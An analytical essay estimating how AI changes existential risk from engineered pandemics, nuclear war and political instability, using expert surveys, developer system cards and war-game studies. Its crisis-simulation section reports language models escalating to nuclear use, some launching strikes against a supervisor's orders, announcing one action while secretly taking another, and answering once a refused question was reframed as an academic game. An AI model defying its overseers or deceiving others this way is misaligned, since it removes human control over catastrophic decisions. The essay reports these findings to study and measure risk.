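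Some of the trial's findings fit the second view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to do something. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Other findings count against the view that a lack of tacit skill explains the failures. Experts had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded. Most people failed later, and one of the tasks that stopped them involved planning with DNA sequences. On that task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are errors of knowledge, which newer models may well correct. Hong and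 colleagues mention specialized biology systems, released since the trial, that make far fewer such mistakes.

A third possibility is that novices can't use the knowledge a model has. They may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. This would explain why models that beat experts on tests did so little for beginners. It also fits the finding that people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. If this is the main obstacle, people who already have some training will gain the most from AI.

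Righetti's interviews with experts suggest that the question is too simple. Many of the experts said that no single hard step stops every attacker, and many described several imperfect barriers instead. If so, removing one barrier does little while the others hold, but removing several at once can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Automation could also make manual skill less important. *Risky Business*, a report by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, may allow fully automated research within a decade. It says that these platforms are already removing the need for years of hands-on training. But a cloud laboratory's operator can refuse suspicious work, a check that an attacker would not face in a private laboratory.

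### What developers say about their models

AI developers test their models for dangerous knowledge of biology and publish the results in documents called system cards. They compare the results with thresholds that mostly distinguish between two kinds of help. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, a forum post on these thresholds, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can substantially help novices make dangerous weapons and "Critical" if it can substantially help experts develop new ones. Anthropic's current levels are similar, with CB-1 covering known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 covering novel ones.

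In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treats its strongest model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, though it calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic considers the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, but is uncertain how limited.

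In September 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026). The public version, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards against some work in biology, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. Anthropic again concluded that the model does not reach CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human labor. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

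The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company policies. But a model that greatly speeds up a team of experts without replacing any of them would seem to meet the old wording and not the new one. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers comes close to describing such a model. So a model rated "below CB-2" in 2026 could still increase the risk considerably.

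These findings cover what an AI model could help someone do, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way. They are most useful for showing which group's figures to adjust in an estimate. Righetti's risk model leaves out well-resourced teams, so the risk from the help that worries Anthropic most would be added to his figures.

### Forecasts with and without a capability

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on how AI would change the risk. With no assumption about AI's capabilities, the median expert gave a 0.3% probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

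This design comes close to measuring AI's contribution, which is the difference in total risk between two worlds. The same people estimate the risk of the same event in the same year, and only the assumption about AI changes. Nobody has to decide whether to attribute a future epidemic to AI or to biology, and the subtraction removes epidemics that would have happened anyway. The difference, 1.2 percentage points a year, is roughly how much the capability adds to the risk of this one kind of event.

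It is only roughly that, because the 0.3% does not describe a world without the capability. It is an average over futures in which AI has the capability and futures in which it doesn't. Let q be the chance that an expert gave to AI reaching it in time, and r the risk if AI doesn't:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

If q was 10%, then r is about 0.17%, and the capability adds 1.33 points, not 1.2. Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so q was probably small and the correction with it. (Group medians also need not satisfy the equation exactly, as one person's probabilities should.)

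Like answers to Ord's question about great-power war, a conditional forecast can also confuse evidence with cause. An expert who imagines AI passing a virology test by 2026 may infer that AI is advancing fast in general, with better robots, planning and vaccine design. The forecast then includes the effects of those other advances as well as the effects of the virology capability.

When the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio compared o3 with the virologists, they found that the capability most experts had not expected until after 2030 already existed. By the experts' own earlier answers, their risk estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. A later survey by the same institute suggests that people's estimates did not rise that much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity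 experts and virologists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because this was a different panel, but the survey's definition of an outbreak was if anything broader, since it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. People may overestimate how much a test result will change their minds.

The later panel also predicted the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecasts were success rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, nine raised it, and 30 left it unchanged. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

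Parry and colleagues then asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without it. This fivefold improvement roughly doubled the median forecast, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Multiplying the success rate of everyone except the biology PhDs by five also roughly doubles Righetti's estimate of annual risk, from 0.16% to 0.33%. The panel did not expect such a trial result soon. It predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

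In the first round of this survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference. The category includes accidental leaks as well as attacks. AI could affect the risk of leaks separately, for instance by making dangerous research faster and more common, but Righetti's model covers only deliberate attacks.

### Where AI and its safeguards lower the risk

Experts in the first survey also estimated how much safeguards might reduce the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two sets of precautions were also in place. One set would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models private and make the models' safeguards hard to bypass. The other would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

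Compared with the 0.3% baseline, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk in this scenario, and the precautions remove 0.85 of them, or nearly 90%. AI's contribution is therefore 0.95 points when compared with the world the experts expected, and 0.85 when compared with a world with good governance. Most of the added risk looks avoidable, at least to these experts. But the precautions are demanding, because some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and an attacker can turn to whichever DNA supplier has the weakest checks.

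The reduction from 1.25% to 0.4% is not a benefit of AI. Private models and strong safeguards limit the harm that AI itself does. Checks on DNA orders work without AI and would also stop attackers who did not use a chatbot, so a small part of the reduction may be unrelated to AI. AI protects people only through what it adds to such defenses. For example, it could help DNA suppliers recognize dangerous orders that a simpler check would miss, which would lower the share of attackers who succeed outside the laboratory.

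AI might reduce the risk at the later steps of an attack by helping health authorities spot an unfamiliar disease while only a few people have it, or by shortening the search for a vaccine. Righetti gets his 20% chance of an epidemic from three rough guesses: a 40% chance that known viruses include one that could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Detection and quarantine change only the last of these. To cancel a sevenfold increase in attempts that reach that point, they would have to lower the 80% to about 11%.

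Besides preventing epidemics, good countermeasures make the ones that do occur less deadly. They also help against natural diseases, which misuse of AI doesn't make more common. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and biorisk experts gave them 0.85%. AI could therefore save many lives in natural pandemics while still increasing the danger from weapons.

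A model can also advise a would-be attacker on the day of its release, while a vaccine designed with AI's help still has to be tested, manufactured and distributed. But defenders have more money and can work openly, which may matter more in the long run. None of the forecasts above includes a separate estimate of how much protection AI provides, so a net estimate for biology has to rely on judgment for that part.

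### From an epidemic to an existential catastrophe

An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be a disaster, but it would kill about one person in 80,000. Covid-19 caused around 20 million excess deaths in three years, some 200 times as many, and did not come close to ending civilization. A forecast of such epidemics has to be multiplied by a further probability before it can go into an estimate of existential risk:

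annual existential risk = annual chance of an epidemic × chance that such an epidemic becomes existential

Call the last term c. It combines the chance that an outbreak which has killed 100,000 people goes on to kill a large part of humanity, and the chance that the survivors, if there are any, never recover. Suppose for illustration that the Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 0.3% and 1.5% held every year for a century. The chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from 26% to 78%. The effect on existential risk depends almost entirely on c:

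| c (assumed) | Existential risk over a century at 0.3% a year | At 1.5% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.30% | 1.49% | 1.19 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.12 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% | 0.015% | 0.012 points |

The invented example above, in which misuse added 1.5 points to pandemic risk, implies a c of a little over 1 in 100. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics implies a c of about 1 in 9 if epidemics came at the lower rate, and about 1 in 44 at the higher one. Either Ord expected far more attacks than these forecasters do, or he thought a much larger share of them would be fatal to humanity.

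Nobody can observe c, but forecasts of events of different sizes give some idea of it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) collects forecasts up to 2100. For all causes together, superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe at about 9% and the risk of extinction at 1%, which implies that about one catastrophe in nine would end in extinction. Experts put the risks at 20% and 6%, which implies nearly one in three. For pathogens, the figures are 1% for catastrophe and 0.01% or less for extinction, which suggests a ratio of at most 1 in 100. That ratio starts from a disaster much larger than 100,000 deaths and leaves out collapses from which humanity never recovers.

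The historical record of epidemics is of limited use for estimating how many epidemics that kill 100,000 people would go on to kill a tenth of humanity, which is about 8,000 times as many. Epidemic sizes roughly follow a *power law*, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size doubles. If the chance falls with the square root of the size, about 1 in 90 of these epidemics would get that far. If it falls in direct proportion, only 1 in 8,000 would. A modest disagreement about how fast the chance falls therefore changes the answer almost ninetyfold, and Righetti assumes that it falls faster still once an epidemic passes about a million deaths. Deliberate attacks may not follow the natural pattern, since an attacker might look for the deadliest virus or settle for the easiest one to make.

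The value of c also need not be the same with and without AI. If AI mainly enables novices to make known viruses, the extra epidemics will probably be milder than average, because doctors understand those viruses and may have vaccines for them. Multiplying the whole increase by an average c would then exaggerate AI's contribution. If AI mainly helps experts design something new, the extra epidemics will probably be worse than average, and the same calculation would understate its contribution. In a further scenario, Righetti assumes that AI also helps find more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. A model that crosses the threshold for novel weapons could therefore add more existential risk than one that helps many more novices, even if it leads to fewer attacks.

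## How much AI changes the risk of nuclear war

A nuclear war that ended humanity's prospects would normally start with a crisis between states that have nuclear weapons. One of them would have to use a weapon, the exchange would have to become large, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. As for biological weapons, the estimate is a product:

existential risk = chance of a crisis × chance that it turns nuclear × chance that the exchange becomes large × chance that the damage is existential

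AI could raise or lower each of these. This section excludes wars that a misaligned AI engineers to gain power, which count as direct AI risk under the rule for mixed cases.

### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

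These forecasts are for the actual future, including any effects of AI. Participants with high estimates often cited new military technologies as a reason, so adding a separate effect of AI to the 5% would probably count some of that effect twice.

Participants also estimated how likely certain events were before 2030, and how their forecast for 2045 would change if they knew each event would happen. This table gives the experts' median answers. The last column uses those answers to show how much the risk would rise from the 5% forecast if the event became a tenth more likely.

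| Event before 2030 | Chance | Forecast multiplied by | Added risk if a tenth more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 0.22 points |
| Russia fights a NATO country other than the US | 10% | 3 | 0.11 points |
| Russia fights the US | 5% | 3.1 | 0.06 points |
| India fights Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 0.05 points |
| A state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.01 points |

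If China invades Taiwan, the risk of catastrophe is 2.3 × 5% = 11.5%. With a 25% chance of invasion and an overall risk of 5%, the risk if China doesn't invade must be about 2.8%. Raising the chance of invasion to 27.5% therefore adds 2.5% × (11.5 − 2.8), or about 0.22 percentage points, to the overall risk.

If these answers are roughly right, AI could do more harm by making wars between nuclear powers slightly more likely than by causing false alarms. Doubling the chance of a mistaken launch before 2030 would add only 0.13 points. But a mistaken launch is also one of the ways a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear, so the other rows already include some of its danger. Williams and colleagues point out that the multipliers reflect both what an event would cause and what it would reveal about relations between states.

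None of this covers the chance that the damage is existential. Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports on the nuclear questions in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. Experts gave nuclear weapons an 8% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.55% chance of causing extinction. Superforecasters gave 4% and 0.074%. On these figures, about one in 15 wars of that size would end in extinction according to the experts, and one in 54 according to the superforecasters. The share should be much lower for wars that kill 10 million people, because a tenth of humanity is about 800 million. Counting collapses from which the survivors never recover would raise it.

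### Ways AI could raise the risk

Early-warning systems combine satellite and radar data to detect incoming missiles. In 1983, a Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. An AI system that made such mistakes would raise the chance that a crisis turns nuclear, and it could start a crisis in calm times. It would be especially dangerous if officers trusted it more than Petrov trusted the Soviet one.

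AI could also give leaders less time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists shorter response times among the ways AI could make failures more harmful. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (superintelligence, the US government's current name for AI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He adds that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Speed makes it more likely that a crisis turns nuclear and that a first strike leads to a large exchange, because leaders have less time to stop.

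Better tracking threatens weapons that survive by hiding. A state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its own weapons would survive to strike back, which is why several states keep missiles on submarines or trucks. If AI could find these in sonar and satellite data, their owner would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, and to fire many at once. That would raise the chance of nuclear use and the likely size of the exchange. However, the median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues would not change the forecast on learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect. One possible reason is that finding some submarines is far easier than destroying all of them at once.

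Cyber intrusion mostly affects the chance that a crisis turns nuclear. An attacker with AI tools might plant a false warning or cut a government's link to its forces. Even an intrusion meant only for spying could look like preparation for a first strike, since the victim can't easily tell what the intruder intends.

The effect of automated conventional forces is less obvious. Governments might enter more confrontations if machines do the fighting, which would raise the chance of a crisis, and automated forces on both sides might escalate before anyone intervenes. But a government can overlook the loss of a drone more easily than the death of a pilot. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI, think that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe on their own in the near term, because existing weapons of mass destruction kill more cheaply. They see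 much more danger in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. They also expect technical and organizational obstacles to slow many armed forces' adoption of AI.

The remaining mechanism is fear of a rival's progress in AI. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive lead through AI might sabotage the rival's data centers or attack before the lead becomes permanent. This could happen without any military AI, and even if the belief were mistaken. It would mainly raise the chance of a crisis. Judging by the Taiwan row in the table, even a small effect on the chance of war between great powers would matter, but there is hardly any direct evidence on how large the effect is.

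### Ways AI could lower the risk

An AI system that compared data from many sensors might have recognized the alarm of 1983 as false before it reached Petrov. Fewer false alarms would lower the chance that a crisis turns nuclear, but the benefit depends on how people react to the alarms that remain:

risk of a mistaken launch ≈ number of false alarms × chance that leaders act on each one

Suppose, for illustration, that leaders act on one false alarm in 1,000. If AI removes 90% of false alarms and nothing else changes, the risk from false alarms falls by 90%. But if leaders also come to trust the system so much that they act on one false alarm in 50, the risk doubles instead. Tests of a warning system should therefore include the people who use it.

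AI could also make arms control easier to verify, for example by counting missile launchers in satellite images. Treaties that limit or reduce weapons lower the likely size of a nuclear exchange, and the trust they create may prevent some crises. But almost the same capability could be used to track mobile missiles for an attack. Governments that want verification without this threat would have to agree on what to count and how precisely to locate it.

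In a crisis, AI could translate messages, check rumors and summarize what the other side's forces are doing. Analysts could then finish sooner, which would give leaders more time to think, as long as they didn't use that time to act faster. The survey by Williams and colleagues gives some idea of how much better information might help. The median expert expected a secure communications network among the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster expected 15%. For reviews of each state's safeguards against accidental and mistaken use, the median expert expected a 20% cut and the median superforecaster 10%.

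Neither policy requires AI, so only the risk reduction that AI adds should be attributed to it. By the experts' estimates, the network would remove 1.25 of the 5 points of risk. If AI tools accounted for a fifth of that, they would remove 0.25 points, slightly more than AI would add by making an invasion of Taiwan a tenth more likely. The one-fifth share is invented to illustrate that AI's protective effects could be as large as its harmful ones.

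### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers have let language models play national leaders in invented crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which some of 12 later models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

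Payne's own simulation is among the most detailed so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each side secretly chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce a different action from the one it took. Occasionally, a rule simulating accidents replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

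| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself, so the 14% for GPT-5.2 means two cases. The accident rule caused both, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen very aggressive moves. Gemini chose the only deliberate all-out war. Of the 42 sides, 32 used tactical nuclear weapons, but only three reached all-out war.

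GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates of nuclear use. It tested eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios in many variants and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model had to recommend one of five actions. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. The share of answers that recommended either using or threatening to use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

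Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and several differences between them help explain the gap. One is length, as Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If the turns were independent, a 2% chance of nuclear use on each would give a 28% chance over 16 turns. GPT-5.2's 64% would require a chance of about 6% per turn. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the design, since Payne's models competed to win, often before a deadline, while Jensen's answered one question at a time.

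Other details of the setup also affect what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues put the same question to each model five times, with the options in a different order, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same history of a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese rather than English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

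For all these reasons, nobody can read the probability of a war from the share of games that end in one. The games begin in a crisis, so they contain no information about how often crises happen. The researchers also chose the scenarios to be interesting, not to represent the crises that real governments will face. And no government is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear strike. A more realistic danger is that a model advises the people who decide. In that case, the effect on the chance that a crisis turns nuclear is roughly:

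change = share of crises in which leaders consult a model × chance that they follow it × (chance that it recommends nuclear use − chance that they would use nuclear weapons without it)

The simulations measure only what the model recommends, and only in invented crises. If leaders would be more willing to use nuclear weapons than their AI adviser, the result is negative, meaning the adviser lowers the risk. Lamparth's comparison with experts suggests the opposite, but it covered older models and included no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The simulations do show that a model's restraint in one setting does not guarantee restraint in another, which is a good reason to test any system a government plans to use in a crisis.

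### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

The ideal evidence would be forecasts of nuclear catastrophe from the same people under both slow and rapid AI progress. The closest large survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers all catastrophes together. It was conducted in May and June 2026 and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The median share of all catastrophic risk that experts attributed to AI was about 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

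Nuclear war could account for much of that increase or almost none of it. The experts' written reasons suggest that they also counted in different ways. Some thought AI would become so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others treated nuclear war and similar dangers as separate risks. Asking the experts about nuclear deaths in both scenarios would avoid this problem.

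One Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), combines AI with nuclear weapons. In October 2025, its 34 forecasters gave a 30% chance that deterrence would no longer hold five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). That is high, given that nuclear peace is supposed to depend on deterrence. But deterrence could end without a war if one state became impossible to threaten. There is also no matching forecast for a world without AGI, so we can't calculate how much of the 30% to attribute to AGI.

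### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made this promise together in November 2024. *Η απειλή των πυρηνικών όπλων στα χρόνια της ΑΙ* (2025), an opinion article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, notes that their simple statement took more than a year to negotiate and that Russia has opposed similar wording in international bodies.

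The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the 2024 accord as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The wording Ta Nea quotes is narrower and covers only the decision to use them. A government can comply with that wording and still let AI interpret radar data, rank targets and advise the president. It rules out a machine launching nuclear weapons on its own, but in most of the mechanisms above, a person makes the final decision.

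AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war is also hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A commander's reliance on an AI program is harder to inspect than a missile stockpile because inspectors cannot see it from outside.

The two governments returned to the subject in 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had prompted new discussions. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May to launch a dialogue on AI. After their summit in late September, the governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous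 AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to require their companies to report incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

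An incident channel could help with a problem that Payne built into his games, where a side that escalated by accident had no reliable way to convince its opponent that it was an accident. The channel should lower the chance that a crisis turns nuclear, but by less than the 25% that experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected from the network, because the network would connect all nuclear-armed states and serve in any crisis, while the channel connects two of them and concerns AI. The two governments have already agreed to the channel, so its expected effect belongs in the estimate for AI on its current course. Subtracting it again as a benefit of better governance would count it twice.

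### Could AI account for most of the risk?

A commenter on the EA Forum made a much bolder estimate. They thought faster AI progress could make nuclear war more likely, and would "weakly guess" that AI-linked risks might account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years or so. They admitted to having no great basis for quantifying this. The guess is still worth testing because, if it is right, AI is the main issue in nuclear security.

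If the yearly risk in the survey by Williams and colleagues stayed constant, the experts' 5% by 2045 would become about 7% over 30 years, and the superforecasters' 1% would become about 1.4%. If AI accounts for more than half of that, the risk without further AI would be below 3.5% or 0.7%, so AI would have to at least double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, after subtracting any protection it gives. Doubling the risk is nearly as large an effect as the experts expected from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which multiplied their forecasts by 2.3.

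Expert estimates of the total risk of nuclear war have not obviously risen since 2015. Williams and colleagues cite a poll from that year in which the median national security expert saw a 5% chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years, or about 0.2% a year. Experts polled in 2024 gave about 0.24% a year for a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people, a lower threshold. If AI had already doubled the risk and other dangers had stayed the same, we would expect a clearer rise. The comparison is rough because the polls covered different people and different events, and the experts polled in 2024 may have given little thought to the AI systems of the 2030s and 2040s.

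Whether the guess is true depends largely on what "AI-linked" means. By 2045, nearly every warning system and military headquarters may use AI in some way, so almost any nuclear war would involve it. If any involvement counts, the guess could easily be true even if AI added no risk, or reduced it because better warning systems had prevented other wars. If "AI-linked" means, more strictly, that most of the risk would disappear without further AI, the available evidence doesn't rule the guess out but gives it little support.

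Even the stricter reading would make only a small difference to how much existential risk is attributed to AI. Half of Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war is 0.05 percentage points, compared with the 10 points he gave to AI. Half of the tournament experts' 0.55% is about 0.28 points. For someone who works on preventing nuclear war, however, learning that half of the danger came from AI would greatly change where to start.

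## How much AI changes the risk from political and economic instability

AI can worsen political and economic instability, which is a risk factor for other catastrophes. Mass unemployment or a rigged election would not destroy humanity's long-term potential by itself, but it might make governments worse at containing a pandemic or more willing to risk a war. AI is therefore one step further from the catastrophe here than when it helps someone build a virus or raises a false alarm of incoming missiles.

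An exclusive list of catastrophes has no entry for instability, so its effect appears only inside other entries, such as pandemics, nuclear war, permanent tyranny and direct AI risk. An estimate needs two numbers for each of these hazards:

AI's contribution through instability ≈ risk that instability adds to the hazard × share of that instability due to AI

Multiplying two guesses also multiplies their errors. If each could be three times too high, the product could be nine times too high.

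Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, made an early case that AI could raise existential risk through political and economic instability long before anyone builds AGI. They started from documented effects, such as surveillance and online disinformation, and diagrammed the paths from AI to the main sources of existential risk. In their diagram, tension between states affects five of the six sources, while AI's effect on the relationship between states and citizens leads only to lasting repression. They tentatively concluded that tension between states deserves the most attention.

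The number of arrows is a poor guide to the size of AI's effect, as they acknowledge, because some of the risks are far larger than others. The map also leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it covers only gross effects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that evidence of a harmful mechanism is not evidence that the harm could become permanent. Permanence is the hardest step to establish for all four of the chains that follow.

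### Job loss and unrest

Suppose AI replaces workers faster than they can find new jobs. Incomes fall, people lose faith in their governments, and voters turn to leaders who promise to punish someone. A government busy with riots may neglect disease surveillance, or start a conflict abroad to win support at home. The resulting catastrophe would be a pandemic or a war.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* classes this kind of unrest as "decay", meaning failures that make civilization more fragile without a single decisive disaster. It rates decay as highly plausible but of low to moderate severity, because decay has no obvious path to an existential catastrophe unless dangerous weapons also spread. Martin says the ratings rest on intuition rather than rigorous evidence.

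The link between job loss and unrest is also uncertain. The Depression of the 1930s helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, but American democracy survived it. Much depends on how governments respond. AI-driven unemployment would differ from a depression because the economy could be producing more than before, and a willing government could tax some of the extra output to support people who lost their jobs.

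This chain might still matter through its effect on other dangers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that disruption in one area can weaken the institutions that manage another. Estimating this effect would require judging, for example, how much worse a distracted government would be at stopping an outbreak, and how much of the distraction was due to AI.

### Concentration of power

A few companies or officials might use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this can happen without any AI system misbehaving, simply because fewer actors come to control AI's capabilities.

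Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe two early signs. Governments in every major region, including democracies, have adopted AI surveillance. Technology companies have also pressured governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) describes corporate power as increasingly tied to military power, partly because states depend on infrastructure that private companies control.

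These examples fall far short of a permanent tyranny, and Australia and the companies reached an agreement. Martin thinks global totalitarianism is unlikely and expects a modest increase in authoritarianism, which would be harmful but not existential. However, AI might make a tyranny last longer, because dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and they would depend on them less if machines did that work.

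If people used AI to set up a permanent tyranny, it would count under this heading, with AI's part classed as amplification. Concentrated power can also raise or lower other risks. Keeping the most advanced models private was one of the precautions experts expected to reduce biological risk, but it leaves control of those models with a few companies. Martin describes a similar conflict, in which governments introduce surveillance to stop terrorists from using dangerous AI and then never end the surveillance. An estimate that credits such measures with preventing pandemics should also include the risk of tyranny they create.

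### Damage to shared information

Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and often favor posts that provoke anger. Other AI tools make convincing fake videos. These also make it easier to deny the truth, since a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake.

In a pandemic, people who distrust health authorities may refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine. In Righetti's model, even if distrust made quarantine useless, the chance that a suitable virus spreads could rise only from 80% to 100%, which would multiply the chance of an epidemic by 1.25. Distrust could do much more damage once an outbreak became an epidemic, by helping it reach more people.

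False information could also help start a nuclear war. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence, autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war* considers how a third party might provoke a war between two nuclear powers by spreading fake news during a crisis. The danger would be greatest if the powers' communications were already compromised and their leaders had little time to check the news.

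Some of this harm would occur without further AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that disinformation campaigns have succeeded mainly with "cheap fakes", which need no advanced technology. They take this as a sign of how effective AI-made fakes could be. But if crude fakes already persuade the people who can be persuaded, better ones may add little.

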